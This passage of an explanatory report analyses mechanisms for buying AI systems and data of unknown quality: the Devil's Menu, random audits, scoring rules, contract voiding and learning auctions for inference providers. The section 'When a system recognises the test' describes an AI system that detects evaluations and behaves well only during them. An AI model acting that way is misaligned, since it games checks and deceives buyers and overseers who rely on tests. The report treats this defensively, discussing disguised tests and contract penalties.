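The menu also does better when the buyer may run it again, but only if sellers are impatient enough. The proof requires sellers, except for one who is perfectly patient, to value a payment in the second round at less than *k*/[*q*(*k* − 1 + *q*)] of the same payment now. With one group out of five, this limit is 1, so any impatience is enough. With three out of five it is 0.24, which would be extraordinary impatience for a company waiting a few weeks. According to the paper, the limit is stricter than necessary, but the paper doesn't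 calculate by how much.

### What happens if the counts are wrong?

Gersbach and colleagues prove that the menu still draws out honest claims when the buyer doesn't know the exact counts and knows only how they differ between groups. Suppose a newly discovered security flaw turns one good system in every group into a poor one, so each group has three high-quality sellers instead of the expected four. The buyer ranks the groups by the number of "high" claims minus the number it expected. With honest claims, every group scores −1, so the groups are still tied.

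Errors that affect only some groups are more serious. Suppose the buyer believes that every group has four high-quality sellers, but one group has only two. If everyone is honest, that group has a ratio of 2/4 and is sure to win. If one of its low-quality sellers says "high", the ratio rises to 3/4, the group still wins, and that seller collects 100.5. If a second one also lied, the group would be in a tie and that seller would expect 20.5, less than the 21 it gets for saying "low", so only one lies. The buyer pays the high price for three systems, one of which is poor, when it wanted four good ones.

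The ranking therefore favours the groups whose quality the buyer most overestimates. A group with five good systems where the buyer expected four would never win, even if all its members were honest. The authors expect their result to hold under weaker conditions than those they prove it for, and leave the exact conditions to later work. But it clearly fails when errors are independent and this large.

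The authors suggest that a buyer could get reliable counts from companies that hold data on individual sellers and aren't allowed to disclose it, but can sell totals for a region or an age group. If there are very many sellers, the buyer can also divide them at random, so that each group has nearly the same share of good systems. This doesn't work well with 50 sellers. If 20 of them have good systems and the buyer forms five random groups of ten, the number of good systems in a group typically differs from four by about 1.4. In groups of 1,000 with the same share of good systems, the number would typically differ from 400 by about 14, a much smaller proportion.

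The buyer could instead test some sellers in each group. But it would usually have to test nearly all the systems in a group of ten to be certain how many were good, and then it wouldn't need the menu. This problem is worse in groups of one or two sellers.

### What if reservation prices differ?

The model also assumes that all sellers of the same quality have the same reservation price. If some high-quality sellers would accept 80 and others need 120, the second group would reject an offer of 100.5. Those sellers have no reason to say "high", so the number of claims no longer matches the number of good systems. The buyer could raise the price to 120.5, but that would overpay everyone else and make lying more attractive.

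A reservation price of zero for poor systems is also questionable, because even a poor model costs something to run. If low-quality sellers need at least 10, the payments to them have to rise, and θ becomes 29. The total becomes 840, because the buyer now pays 11 each for 24 poor systems in groups it didn't select.

The buyer can reduce this by buying only a few of the poor systems. It could give each of those 24 sellers a one-in-ten chance to sell for 20, which is worth the same to a seller whose cost is 10. The average total would then be 624. Gersbach and colleagues make a similar suggestion for the six-price version.

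### Can sellers trust the buyer?

By the end of the second stage, the buyer knows the quality of every system. It would then like to pay 402 for four good ones and keep the 150 it promised to low-quality sellers. If low-quality sellers expect this, they have no reason to be honest. The buyer must commit to its price list in a way it can't undo, and it must show sellers that it has about 1,000 available, so that they believe it would pay if they all said "high".

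The paper's result on limited commitment lets the buyer run the mechanism a second time but assumes that it follows the rules within each run, so the result doesn't cover this case. To bind the buyer, the paper suggests a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes the payments automatically. A public agency could bind itself almost as firmly by publishing a tender that a court would enforce, although auditors may object to a contract that obliges the agency to buy systems it knows are poor.

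### Can sellers collude?

Low-quality sellers in the same group gain nothing by agreeing to lie, because the buyer chooses another group. An agreement across all five groups is more dangerous. If all 30 low-quality sellers lie, each expects 20.5 instead of 5.0. A seller that breaks the agreement gets 21, only 0.5 more than by keeping to it. In theory, that gain is enough to make a seller break the agreement, but a small side payment, or the prospect of meeting again in next year's tender, could easily outweigh it.

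The buyer can make the agreement less stable by raising θ. If θ is 40, a seller would gain 19.5 by breaking the agreement, and the buyer would pay 114 more.

Collusion between high-quality and low-quality sellers in one group is harder to prevent. A high-quality seller expects to earn only 0.1 from the menu, so a low-quality neighbour can persuade it to say "low" with a small payment. The group's ratio then falls to 3/4, and the buyer will certainly select it. The six low-quality sellers get 21 each instead of an expected 5.0, and the buyer gets three good systems instead of four. Under the six-price rules, the group would win outright and each of the six would get 99.5. The cheaper version of the menu is therefore much more vulnerable to such collusion.

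Gersbach and colleagues conclude that collusion within a group does no harm, but consider only collusion among sellers of the same kind. They also leave open what happens when one seller owns several items. A company with sellers in every group could coordinate their claims without having to persuade anyone.

Companies could also profit from duplicate entries. A low-quality seller expects 5.0 just for taking part, so a company that entered the same poor model under ten names would expect 50. If it reported them all as "low", the extra entries would not change any group's ratio, but the buyer would have to pay for them.

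### Where AI markets might fit

Gersbach and colleagues don't discuss AI, so applying their menu to AI systems is an extrapolation. It is most plausible where one large buyer deals with many small sellers whose products are either sound or not.

Companies that resell access to other companies' models come fairly close. A reseller either passes requests to the advertised model or substitutes a cheaper one, so there are two kinds of quality. Resellers that deliver the real model pay its developer much the same price, so their reservation prices may be similar. A buyer could group resellers by country or by the software they use.

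*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme part of this market, services that sell access to closed models without documenting where the requests go. It found 17 such services, which 187 academic papers had used, and tested 24 connections at three of them. Eleven connections failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's replies with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official connection and about 37% through each of the three services.

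A hospital shouldn't buy from such services, since they break the developers' terms. But the audit shows how hard it would be to meet the menu's conditions. Even if the 24 connections had been a random sample, the margin of error on the failure rate would be about 20 percentage points either way, and the audit does not extend its results to the other 14 services. Individuals whose identities are not transparent run 15 of the 17 services, so a buyer could not rule out that one person owned several. Four of the services had closed by the time the audit was written up, which would also change the counts.

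AI developers also buy training material from many suppliers. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI about the market for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and is scored. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Interviewees worried most about tasks on which a model can score well without solving them, and one researcher said many environments on the market were useless.

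As the model requires, the developer is a big buyer that can use hundreds of good tasks. But a supplier that sells a thousand tasks can coordinate its claims about all of them, so the sellers in the menu would have to be the individual people who write the tasks, each paid separately. The developer can also try out a task before paying, which may be simpler.

But trials are not always available. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) models a market where sellers of datasets know the quality of their data and buyers don't. It shows that under some conditions there is an approximate equilibrium in which no seller offers a free sample, no matter how many sellers there are. A buyer in such a market has more reason to look for other ways to draw out honest claims.

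Fine-tuned models, which someone has trained further for a particular job, are also numerous, and a buyer could group them by the model they started from. But quality depends on the job. A hospital couldn't infer how many models in a group can handle its discharge letters from a published figure for how many are good at medical writing. Quality with more than two levels would also require a longer list of prices.

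A central purchasing agency might be better placed than a single hospital to use the menu. The paper suggests that a government could use it to buy from many sellers, then resell the items with their quality labelled. A purchasing agency might do the same with licences it could pass on to hospitals, which would then benefit from honest claims they could not have drawn out themselves.

### Buying votes

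The menu began as a way to attack elections. In some electronic voting schemes, a random sample of citizens receives real ballots and everyone else receives decoys that look the same but don't count. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed decoys as a defence because vote buyers would waste money on them. *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots*, by Parkes, Tylkin and Xia, then showed that under some assumptions decoys discourage a vote buyer with a limited budget. *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* (2017) showed that the defence may fail if the buyer can divide citizens into groups. In this attack, holders of real ballots correspond to high-quality sellers and holders of decoys to low-quality ones, and the menu lets the buyer identify the decoys and pay almost nothing for them.

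A lobbyist could also use the menu on voters with ordinary ballots. Paying people who already agree with the lobbyist gains it nothing, so their votes are the low-quality items. The lobbyist can get the counts for each district from opinion polls. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) had already shown that an outsider can control a committee at no cost if it can pay more for votes that prove decisive. The menu adds a way to avoid overpaying supporters.

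The technology for automatic vote buying already exists. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations that make decisions by votes of their token holders, describes smart contracts that let people pay for votes without buying the tokens. A mechanism that works against dishonest sellers works equally well against citizens, so publishing it helps people who buy votes as well as people who buy AI systems. Gersbach and colleagues also conclude that large political parties that cut across districts can protect voters, because they help people in different groups act together.

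### Is the menu fair to sellers?

The abstract of the published version, *Lemons and peaches* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022), describes owners of poor items as "trapped" into selling at a low price. They aren't forced to sell, since they can decline after they see the price, and in the example they expect 5.0 for something they value at nothing. But they lose the chance to pass a poor system off as a good one.

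Honest high-quality sellers have a stronger complaint, because one false claim by another seller in their group can make all four of them lose a sale, and they could not have prevented it. Most tenders judge each bidder on its own offer, so a company that lost because of another seller's lie would have good reason to challenge the result.

High-quality sellers also earn almost nothing when they win. Their expected profit is 0.1, compared with 5.0 for low-quality sellers. Quality is fixed in the model, so this doesn't affect the results. But an AI developer can choose what to build, and under these prices it would earn more by building a poor system. The buyer would get honest claims, but fewer good systems would be on offer in later years.

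Under the six-price version, the buyer could make the two kinds of system equally profitable to sell by paying 105 for a good one instead of 100.5, which would raise the total from 432 to 450. But a good system may also cost more to develop. A high-quality seller has only a one-in-five chance of a sale, so the buyer would have to add another 5 to the price for each extra 1 the seller had spent on quality.

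## How much checking is enough to keep claims honest?

The Devil's Menu draws out honest claims without testing any systems, but it needs many sellers and reliable counts of the good ones. A buyer without these can still use what economists call partial verification, which means checking only some sellers or some claims, checking only some of the time, or using a test that can err. How much checking the buyer needs depends heavily on what a dishonest seller stands to lose.

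### The arithmetic of random audits

Suppose a false claim leaves a seller *G* better off than the truth if the buyer misses it, and *L* worse off if the buyer catches it. The buyer checks a claim with probability *p*, and a check exposes a false claim with probability *s*. On average, lying gains (1 − *ps*)*G* − *psL*, so honesty pays at least as well when

*ps* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Take a seller whose system makes serious mistakes in 5% of a hospital's discharge letters. The seller would gain $20,000 (*G*) if it claimed 3% and wasn't caught, and lose $80,000 (*L*) if it was. To deter the false claim, the chance of catching it, *ps*, must be at least 0.2. If the hospital's test never misses a false claim, checking one claim in five is enough. If the test misses half of them, the hospital has to check two in five.

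Random audits let buyers afford more expensive checks. In the earlier example, where good systems are worth 100 and poor ones 20, checking every system was worthwhile only if each check cost less than 10. A seller with a poor system gains 70 by describing it as good. If the seller would lose 210 when caught, the buyer needs to check only a quarter of the systems described as good, or one in eight of all systems, so each check could cost up to 80. But if a caught seller lost only the sale, *L* would be zero, and the buyer would have to check every claim of high quality.

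Rare faults are much harder to deal with. If a test finds a rare dangerous fault only 5% of the time, *ps* can't exceed 0.05 even when the hospital checks every seller. To keep sellers honest, *L* must then be at least 38, or $380,000, which is 19 times what a seller would gain by lying. The hospital could instead run the test five times. If the runs are independent, they would find the fault 23% of the time, and the original penalty of $80,000 would be enough. But the runs are independent only if each has a fresh chance of triggering the fault, so repeating a test that never triggers it doesn't help.

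Audits also depend on the buyer's commitment to carry them out. If the threat of an audit keeps every seller honest, each audit only confirms what the buyer already believed, and the buyer would save money by skipping it. Sellers who expect the buyer to skip audits will start lying again. A buyer can make the threat believable by publishing how many audits it will carry out and paying for them in advance.

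### Tests that fail honest sellers

Raising the penalty looks like a cheap substitute for checking, since a threatened fine costs the buyer nothing if nobody lies. The trouble is that tests sometimes fail honest sellers. If an honest seller fails a check with probability *f* and then suffers the same loss *L*, the condition becomes

*p*[*s*(*G* + *L*) − *fL*] ≥ *G*.

Suppose the hospital marks 500 letters. A system with a true error rate of 3% will make about 15 serious mistakes, and one with a rate of 5% will make about 25. A strict hospital might fail any seller that claimed 3% and made more than 15 mistakes. This would catch a dishonest seller, whose true rate is 5%, 98% of the time, but it would also fail an honest one 43% of the time. A lenient hospital that allowed 22 mistakes would fail the honest seller only about 3% of the time, but it would catch the dishonest one only 69% of the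 time.

With *G* = 2 and *L* = 8, the hospital must check 32% of claims under the strict test and 30% under the lenient one. The strict test catches more lies but needs slightly more checking because it takes away much of the reward for honesty. It also costs an honest seller about $10,900 on average, compared with about $750 under the lenient test. Honest sellers would add this cost to their prices or stay away.

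Large penalties make this worse. If the earlier test, which finds a rare fault 5% of the time, also fails 1% of safe systems, the penalty has to rise from $380,000 to $475,000. If it fails 4% of them, the penalty has to be $1.9 million, and an honest seller would lose $76,000 on average from being checked. If it fails safe systems as often as dangerous ones, no penalty is large enough to deter false claims.

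### When the seller has little to lose

A small company with $300,000 cannot lose $380,000, even if the contract requires it. Contracts also limit penalties. The US government's AI clause, for instance, caps what a contractor owes for removing its system at 25% of the order. If that were the only penalty and a lie added 10% of the order's value to the contractor's profit, the government would need a 29% chance of catching the lie to deter it. A buyer can hold back part of the price until it finishes checking, but no more than the full price.

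Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, worked out what a buyer should do when the largest possible penalty is too small. In their model, the buyer gives a prize, such as a grant or a fixed-price contract, to one of several sellers. The buyer later learns how good the winner is and, if the winner lied, can take away at most a share *c* of what the prize was worth to it.

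If the buyer chose the highest claim, every seller would make the highest claim possible, even with the penalty. A weak seller has almost no chance of winning if it tells the truth, so it prefers to exaggerate for a good chance at a prize it may partly lose. To keep weak sellers honest, the buyer has to give even the worst of them at least 1 − *c* times the best seller's chance of winning.

When there are many sellers, the best rule is for the buyer to draw the winner at random from a shortlist. The shortlist includes every seller that claims to be above a certain bar and a random share of those that admit to being below it. If *c* is 0.4, that share is about 60%. If half of the sellers are above the bar, the winner is then above it 1/(1 + 0.6) = 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% in a plain lottery. When there are only a few sellers, the buyer should choose the one with the highest claim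 but limit how high or low claims can go.

The share *c* can also stand for an uncertain penalty. If the buyer could take back the whole prize but had only a 5% chance of discovering a lie, *c* would be 0.05 and the winner would be above the bar 51% of the time. Asking sellers about their quality would then be almost pointless. Inviting more sellers would not help either, because the buyer gains nothing from extra sellers beyond a certain number.

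### Checking only when a claim could change the choice

A buyer that can check before it chooses is in a stronger position because a seller caught lying gets nothing. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) found the best rule for a buyer that can check any seller perfectly, at a cost, but can't use payments to influence what sellers say. Their model fits fixed-price contracts, free pilots and grants, where every seller wants to be chosen and none competes on price.

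The buyer names one favoured seller and a threshold in advance. It calculates each seller's net claim by subtracting the cost of checking that seller from the value the seller claims. If no rival's net claim passes the threshold, the favoured seller wins without a check. Otherwise, the buyer checks the seller with the highest net claim, which may be the favoured one, and buys from it if the claim is true.

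Suppose a hospital is choosing among sellers A, B and C. Each system is worth between 0 and 100 to the hospital after subtracting the fixed price, with every value equally likely, and a check costs 8. A is the favoured seller and the threshold is 32, so a rival has to claim more than 40 to pass it once the cost of the check is subtracted.

- If B claims 35 and C claims 38, their net claims are 27 and 30. A wins unchecked, even if its system is worthless.
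- If A claims 60, B claims 70 and C claims 50, the hospital checks B and buys from it if its system really is worth 70.
- If B and C make the same claims but A claims 90, the hospital checks A.

No seller can gain by lying. If C's system is worth 38 and C claims 75, C can win only by passing a check it is certain to fail. A wins whatever it claims if both rivals are below the threshold, but if one of them is above the threshold, A can win only by passing a check.

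To set the threshold, the buyer finds the value *t* at which

∫ *F*(*x*) d*x* = *k*,

where the integral runs from the lowest possible value up to *t*, *F*(*x*) is the chance that the favoured seller's system is worth *x* or less, and *k* is the cost of checking it. The threshold is *t* − *k*. In the example, the integral is *t*²/200, which equals 8 when *t* is 40. If the better rival is worth exactly 40, the better of that rival and A is worth 58 on average. Subtracting 8 for the check leaves 50, which is also what A is worth on average without a check.

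The table shows what the hospital gains on average if all three sellers cost the same to check.

| Cost of a check | A rival must claim more than | How often the hospital checks | Gain, favoured-seller rule | Gain, always checking the best claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 84% | 67.6 | 67.0 |
| 18 | 60 | 64% | 60.2 | 57.0 |
| 32 | 80 | 36% | 53.2 | 43.0 |

Choosing at random without checks would gain 50. When checks are cheap, the favoured-seller rule is hardly better than always checking the best claim. When checks cost 32, always checking the best claim is worse than choosing at random, and the favoured-seller rule is slightly better than both.

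A penalty also lets the buyer check less often. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if a caught liar also loses three times what the contract is worth to it, the buyer needs to carry out only a quarter of the checks, chosen at random. The audit formula gives the same fraction when *G* = 1 and *L* = 3. A check that costs 32 then affects the buyer's choice as one costing 8 would, and the hospital's average gain rises from 53.2 to 67.6. This result assumes that the contract is worth the same to every seller.

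Under this rule, an AI developer could become the favoured seller by withholding records or making its system awkward to test. This is because the buyer should favour the seller with the highest threshold, and thresholds rise with the cost of checking. A seller that costs 8 to check has a threshold of 32, while one that costs 32 has a threshold of 48. Ben-Porath and colleagues accept that a buyer may have to change the rule where sellers can raise their own checking costs. The buyer could, for example, charge each seller for any checking costs above a standard amount.

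A public buyer would also find it hard to explain why one company can win without being checked when the others can't, especially if officials already seem to prefer that company. Choosing the favoured company by lot would address this problem when the companies look alike in advance.

The rule also assumes that a check reveals everything the seller knows. If the hospital can confirm a system's accuracy but not its rare failures, it should ignore what sellers say about rare failures, since they could all give the same answer. Small errors in the check do little harm. If the check reveals nothing, the buyer should pick the seller that looked best beforehand. Ben-Porath and colleagues do not settle the cases in between, which probably include most tests of AI systems.

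### Screening bidders before or after the auction

A buyer that wants sellers to compete on price can let only systems that pass its checks win the auction. It can test every bidder before the auction, or collect the bids first and test the bidders in order of price.

Suppose five bidders each have a 60% chance of passing, and a test costs $10,000. Testing them all in advance costs $50,000. If the hospital starts with the lowest bid and stops at the first system that passes, it needs 1.65 tests on average. Cheap systems may be more likely to fail, which would reduce the saving. If the chances of passing were 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, from the lowest bid to the highest, the hospital would need an average of about 2.5 tests, half as many as testing everyone.

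Testing systems after bidding can undermine a second-price auction, because a seller may gain by bidding above a rival it expects to fail. Suppose sellers A, B and C have costs of 10, 20 and 60, and B's system would fail the test. If all three bid their costs, the hospital buys from A and pays it the next-lowest bid, 20. If A bids 25 instead, the hospital tests B first and rejects it, then tests A and pays it C's bid of 60.

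The hospital can prevent this by paying the winner the lowest bid from a rival whose system also passes. A then receives 60 whether it bids 10 or 25, as it would if the hospital had tested every system in advance. The hospital has to keep testing until it finds a second system that passes, which takes 3.2 tests on average in the example with equal chances. A first-price auction, where the winner receives its own bid, avoids the extra tests, but sellers have to guess how far above their costs to bid.

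There are still good reasons to test first. If each test takes two months, testing bidders one after another could delay the purchase by most of a year. Preparing a bid is also expensive, and some companies may not bother unless they know they qualify. Once the prices are known, an official who fails the cheapest bidder may have to justify giving up a large apparent saving because of a borderline test result.

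Neither order helps the buyer distinguish among the systems that pass. If better systems cost more to supply, the winning system will tend to be one that only just passed, so the buyer should set the pass mark at a quality it would be content with.

### Paying according to how well the claim matches the test

A pass mark treats a seller that exaggerated slightly the same as one that exaggerated a lot if both fall on the same side of it. A buyer can instead adjust the price according to the gap between the claim and the test result, using a proper scoring rule. This is a payment formula whose expected score is highest when the report is true.

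In *LLM eBay*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a marketplace for fine-tuned language models. Buyers look for a model whose writing style is close to what they need, because further training then takes fewer steps. Each seller describes its model's style as a list of numbers. The platform measures the style of the text the model writes in response to hidden prompts.

If one number is enough to describe the style, the seller receives

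*T* = *P* + *λP* × max(2*ry* − *r*², −*δ*)

for each sale. Here *P* is the posted price, *r* is the seller's claim, *y* is the platform's measurement, and *λ* sets how strongly the score affects the payment. The floor, −*δ*, limits what a seller can lose through an unlucky measurement. If the measurement is right on average and the true value is *v*, the expected score without the floor is *v*² − (*r* − *v*)². A false claim therefore costs the seller the square of its error, multiplied by *λP*.

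The same formula could apply to a measure of quality. Suppose a model's true quality is 0.7, the price is 100 and *λ* is 0.6. An honest seller has an expected score of 0.49 and receives 129.4 per sale. If the seller claims 0.9 instead, its expected score falls to 0.45 and it receives 127.0, so the lie costs it 2.4 per sale.

But a higher claim can also attract buyers. Suppose the honest seller makes 100 sales at a profit of 30 each, or 3,000 in total. If the false claim cuts the profit per sale to 27.6 but raises sales by 10%, the seller earns 110 × 27.6 = 3,036. Shen and colleagues prove that truth is a seller's best choice exactly when, for every possible lie, the profit from extra sales is no larger than the loss in score payments. Here the extra sales bring in 10 × 30 = 300 and the lie costs 110 × 2.4 = 264 in score payments, so the seller does better by lying.

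Small exaggerations are especially hard to deter because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. Claiming 0.75 costs the seller only 0.15 per sale, so it is profitable if it raises sales by just over half a percent. The same problem arises when a hospital buys a single system, but there the exaggeration raises the seller's chance of winning instead of the number of sales. If claiming 0.9 raises that chance from 50% to 60%, the seller's expected profit rises from 15 to 16.6.

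The platform reduces the temptation to exaggerate by showing buyers the average of the claim and the measurement, so exaggerating moves a listing only half as far. If buyers saw only the measurement, lying would attract no one and sellers would do best to tell the truth. But buyers would then lose the information in honest claims, which are more precise than a noisy measurement.

Shen and colleagues tested the design with real models and in simulations, and the results differ greatly in size. With the real models, they trained eight versions of each of two small language models, then measured how much further training the chosen version needed for tasks such as answering medical questions. Versions chosen by the combined signal needed 366 steps on average, 8.5% fewer (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 15.9%) than the 400 needed by versions chosen by sellers' claims alone.

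More than half of that gain came from checking alone. A version of the market that measured style but paid every seller a flat price needed about 380 steps, and choosing with perfect knowledge of which model would train fastest would have taken 351. No real sellers were deciding what to claim, so the test shows how well the signal picks models but not whether the payments keep sellers honest.

The simulations had 50 sellers and 500 buyers, and 40% of the sellers exaggerated. The average error in the claims fell from 0.424 to 0.015. Buyers' benefit, net of what they paid for the models, was 96.3% of what it would have been with perfect information, up from 85.5% with claims alone. But Shen and colleagues programmed the sellers to exaggerate less as *λ* rose, by about 70% at the value they used, instead of working out how self-interested sellers would respond to the scoring rule. So the fall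 in false claims is largely an assumption of the simulation.

The floor limits a seller's loss to 12% of the price. In the simulations, no seller lost money with the floor, and almost a third did without it. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own calculation that an honest seller's score would fall below the floor fewer than 3 times in 100,000. The general point about noisy penalties still holds, but the size of the floor's benefit is uncertain.

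### Voiding contracts that fail a check

A buyer can also let sellers compete on claimed quality and refuse to pay if what they deliver is worse than they claimed. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) designed an auction like this for a buyer that wants to estimate something from data, such as how often people agree with an AI model's answers.

Each seller states a price per sample and the variance (noisiness) of its samples. The buyer needs fewer samples when they are less noisy, so it scores each seller by multiplying price by variance, and the lowest score wins. For each sample, the buyer pays the winner the runner-up's score divided by the winner's own claimed variance. The higher that claimed variance, the more samples the buyer orders.

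Suppose seller A's samples cost it $2 each and have a variance of 3, while B's cost $1 and have a variance of 9. If both bid honestly, A wins with the lower score, 6 against 9, although its samples cost twice as much. It receives 9/3 = $3 per sample. If the buyer cares enough about accuracy to order 1,000 samples, A receives $3,000 and profits by $1,000.

Without a check, A would do better by claiming a variance of 2. Its price would rise to $4.50, and the order would fall to 667 samples. It would still receive $3,000, but its costs would fall to $1,333 and its profit would rise to $1,667.

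The buyer therefore estimates the variance from the delivered data and voids the contract if the estimate is worse than the claim. A would then lose the $1,333 it spent collecting the data. Compared with being honest, A gains $667 if the buyer misses the lie and loses $2,333 if the buyer catches it, so by the audit formula a 22% chance of detection is enough.

Honest sellers again need a test that isn't too strict. If the buyer compares its estimate with the claim without allowing for random error, an honest seller will fail about half the time, and A would lose $500 on average by telling the truth. If the test allows for random error and fails honest sellers only 5% of the time, A makes an average profit of $850. With 667 samples and normally distributed errors, this more lenient test would still almost certainly catch a seller that claimed a variance of 2 when the true figure was 3.

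A seller can still get away with a very small exaggeration, or may understate its quality to be safe. Hu and colleagues prove that both distortions matter less as the buyer orders more data. Almost every seller can report nearly truthfully, with a slightly cautious claim about quality and a slightly higher price, and do almost as well as with any other report, without losing money on average. The buyer's extra loss from not knowing quality in advance also shrinks towards zero.

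They also simulated the auction using a public set of images that many people had labelled. Without a check, sellers profited most by exaggerating as much as possible. Both a strict and a lenient test brought the most profitable claim much closer to the truth, but the strict one led sellers to understate their quality considerably. The lenient test worked better with orders of limited size.

A hospital could use a similar rule for discharge letters by counting mistakes in the letters it receives and refusing to pay if there are clearly more than the seller promised. But part of the penalty in the data auction is that the seller loses the money it has already spent collecting samples. An AI company that can serve one more hospital at little cost loses much less when a contract is void. The hospital would have to add a deposit or a fine to get the same effect.

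### When a system recognises the test

Every result so far assumes that the buyer's test shows how the system behaves in ordinary use. It may not if the system recognises the test or the seller knows the questions in advance.

Suppose a test normally exposes half of all false claims. With *G* = 2 and *L* = 8, the hospital has to check 40% of sellers. If the system recognises 60% of tests and behaves well during them, the test exposes only 20% of false claims, and the hospital has to check every seller. If the system recognises more than 60%, no amount of checking is enough without a larger penalty.

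Shen and colleagues simulated both problems. When the hidden prompts leaked only slightly, buyers still got more than 96% of the benefit of perfect information, but that share fell to 61% when most of the measurement reflected leaked prompts. In a separate simulation, where sellers could fully control what the platform measured, buyers got 68.9%. They conclude that their design can't work unless the platform keeps its prompts hidden and changes them. Their proof that telling the truth can be a seller's best choice doesn't cover sellers that adapt their models to the test.

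A hospital could disguise its tests by mixing test cases into the real letters that staff send to the system, at unpredictable times and through the same connection. It could also make it a breach of contract for the system to behave differently under test, so that the seller faces a penalty even if the hospital can't prove that the original quality claim was false. To detect such a difference, the hospital needs records of the system in ordinary use, which it can collect only after buying the system.

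## What can repeated purchases reveal that a single purchase cannot?

A hospital that pays for each discharge letter separately makes thousands of small purchases a year. It usually buys from a provider, a company that runs a model on its own computers and charges for each request. The hospital can grade the letters it receives and, if they are poor, send later requests to another provider, so it doesn't have to rely on a provider's claims about quality.

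The price list would be a poor substitute for that experience. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same tasks to competing providers of six openly available models. Eleven providers ran one version of Llama, and their accuracy on multi-step mathematics ranged from 40% to 75%. More expensive providers were faster, but price had almost no correlation with accuracy (a median of 0.05). A buyer who always chose the cheapest provider would have been more than five points below the best accuracy in 28% of model-task combinations. Always choosing the most expensive provider would have lowered that share to 17%, at 3.67 times the price.

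### An auction that learns from graded answers

Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, designed a platform that sends a user's requests to competing inference providers, which run trained models to answer them. Providers bid only on price, and the platform measures quality itself.

1. Each provider answers one request at a fixed maximum price, then names a standing bid for future requests. It can change the bid after each request it serves.
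2. The platform grades every answer from 0 to 1 and keeps an average for each provider.
3. Before each new request, the platform lists the providers that might meet the user's quality threshold. A provider stays on the list if its average plus a margin of error reaches the threshold, so the platform gives it the benefit of the doubt.
4. If some providers on the list have served too few requests, the platform picks one of them at random and pays it the maximum price. Otherwise, the request goes to the lowest bidder on the list, after a discount that favours providers with few graded answers.
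5. A provider that wins on price receives the highest bid with which it would still have won, up to the maximum price.

Suppose the maximum price is 10 cents a letter, provider A bids 2 cents and provider B bids 3. If both have 10,000 graded answers, A wins and receives 3 cents. If A has 10,000 but B has only 1,000, the platform subtracts 0.35 cents from A's bid and 1.01 from B's before comparing the bids. A still wins, because its adjusted bid is 1.65 cents and B's is 1.99, but it receives only 2.35 cents, since any higher bid would have lost to B.

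The discounts and the list both depend on the margin of error, which is

*w*(*m*) = √[ln(2π²*Nm*²/(3*δ*)) / (2*m*)].

Here *m* is the number of graded answers from that provider, *N* is the number of providers, and *δ* limits the chance that the platform ever drops a provider that meets the threshold. With five providers and *δ* = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(658*m*²). After 100 answers it equals 15.7, so the margin is √(15.7/200), or about ±0.28. The margin falls to ±0.10 after 1,000 answers and ±0.035 after 10,000.

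These margins are wider than an ordinary 95% margin, which would be about ±0.06 for a provider that gets 90 of 100 answers right. The platform needs wider margins because it rechecks every provider before each request, and the guarantee has to hold for all those checks together.

That caution would require the hospital to grade many letters. Suppose it wants 97% of letters to be free of serious mistakes and a provider achieves 95%. The platform would typically need about 34,000 graded letters from that provider before dropping it. At five minutes a letter, doctors would spend more than 2,800 hours grading. The design therefore suits work that software can grade, such as mathematics or code that has to pass tests. The hospital could use its staff's corrections as grades, but these would omit any mistakes the staff missed.

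### Why providers would bid their costs

A provider may not know what an average request will cost it, so Rontogiannis and colleagues suppose that it bids the average of its costs so far. They prove that this bid never leads to an expected loss, and that no other bid guarantees the provider more. The proof assumes that the provider doesn't know its rivals' costs or quality, or how many requests are still to come. In the worst case, the current request is the last one. The provider then wants to win exactly when the payment covers its cost, and bidding its cost achieves that.

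This result is weaker than in an ordinary second-price auction, where bidding its true cost is a provider's best choice whatever the others do. A provider that expects years of business may not plan for the worst case. For example, two providers could agree to keep their bids high, since each one's bid can set the price the other is paid.

If all providers bid their average costs and at least two meet the threshold, the platform sends nearly all requests to the cheapest qualified provider, and the share going elsewhere keeps shrinking. The average payment approaches the second-lowest cost among qualified providers. With the best settings, the gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of requests, so halving it takes about eight times as many requests.

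### What the experiments found

Rontogiannis and colleagues tested the platform on recorded answers from Llama and Qwen models, with one simulated provider for each model. They ran each experiment 30 times, with 70,000 requests per run. By the end, at least 96% of requests went to the cheapest qualified provider. That provider became the most used after about 10,000 requests on school mathematics problems and 30,000 on graduate-level science questions. One unqualified model in the science test was only 3.7 percentage points below the threshold, and the platform took about 11,000 requests to rule it out.

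The winner's margin over its cost was 10% on the science questions and 71% on the mathematics problems. Only two of four providers qualified in science, but their costs were close. Three of nine qualified in mathematics, but the other two cost much more than the winner. The margin depended on how close the next qualified provider's cost was to the winner's, so a user can't count on a low price just because several providers qualify.

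Users paid 12% less than list price for science and 37% more for mathematics. The recordings contained no costs, so these figures depend on Rontogiannis and colleagues' assumption that every list price was 25% above cost. If the true mark-up were 80%, the auction would have been cheaper than the list price for both tasks. The figures also leave out requests for which the platform paid the maximum price to learn about a provider, a cost that falls on users.

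The simulated providers always bid their average costs, so the experiments show how fast the platform learns when providers are honest. They do not test whether real companies would bid that way.

### When a provider changes

The platform's average gives old answers as much weight as new ones, which is a problem if a provider builds a good record and then switches to a cheaper model. Suppose there are five providers, the threshold is 95%, and one provider gets 97% of its first 10,000 letters right but only 90% after that. It would stay on the list for nearly 16,000 more letters. The platform could count only the latest 1,000 answers, but the margin of error would then stay at ±10 percentage points, too wide to show that 90% is below 95%.

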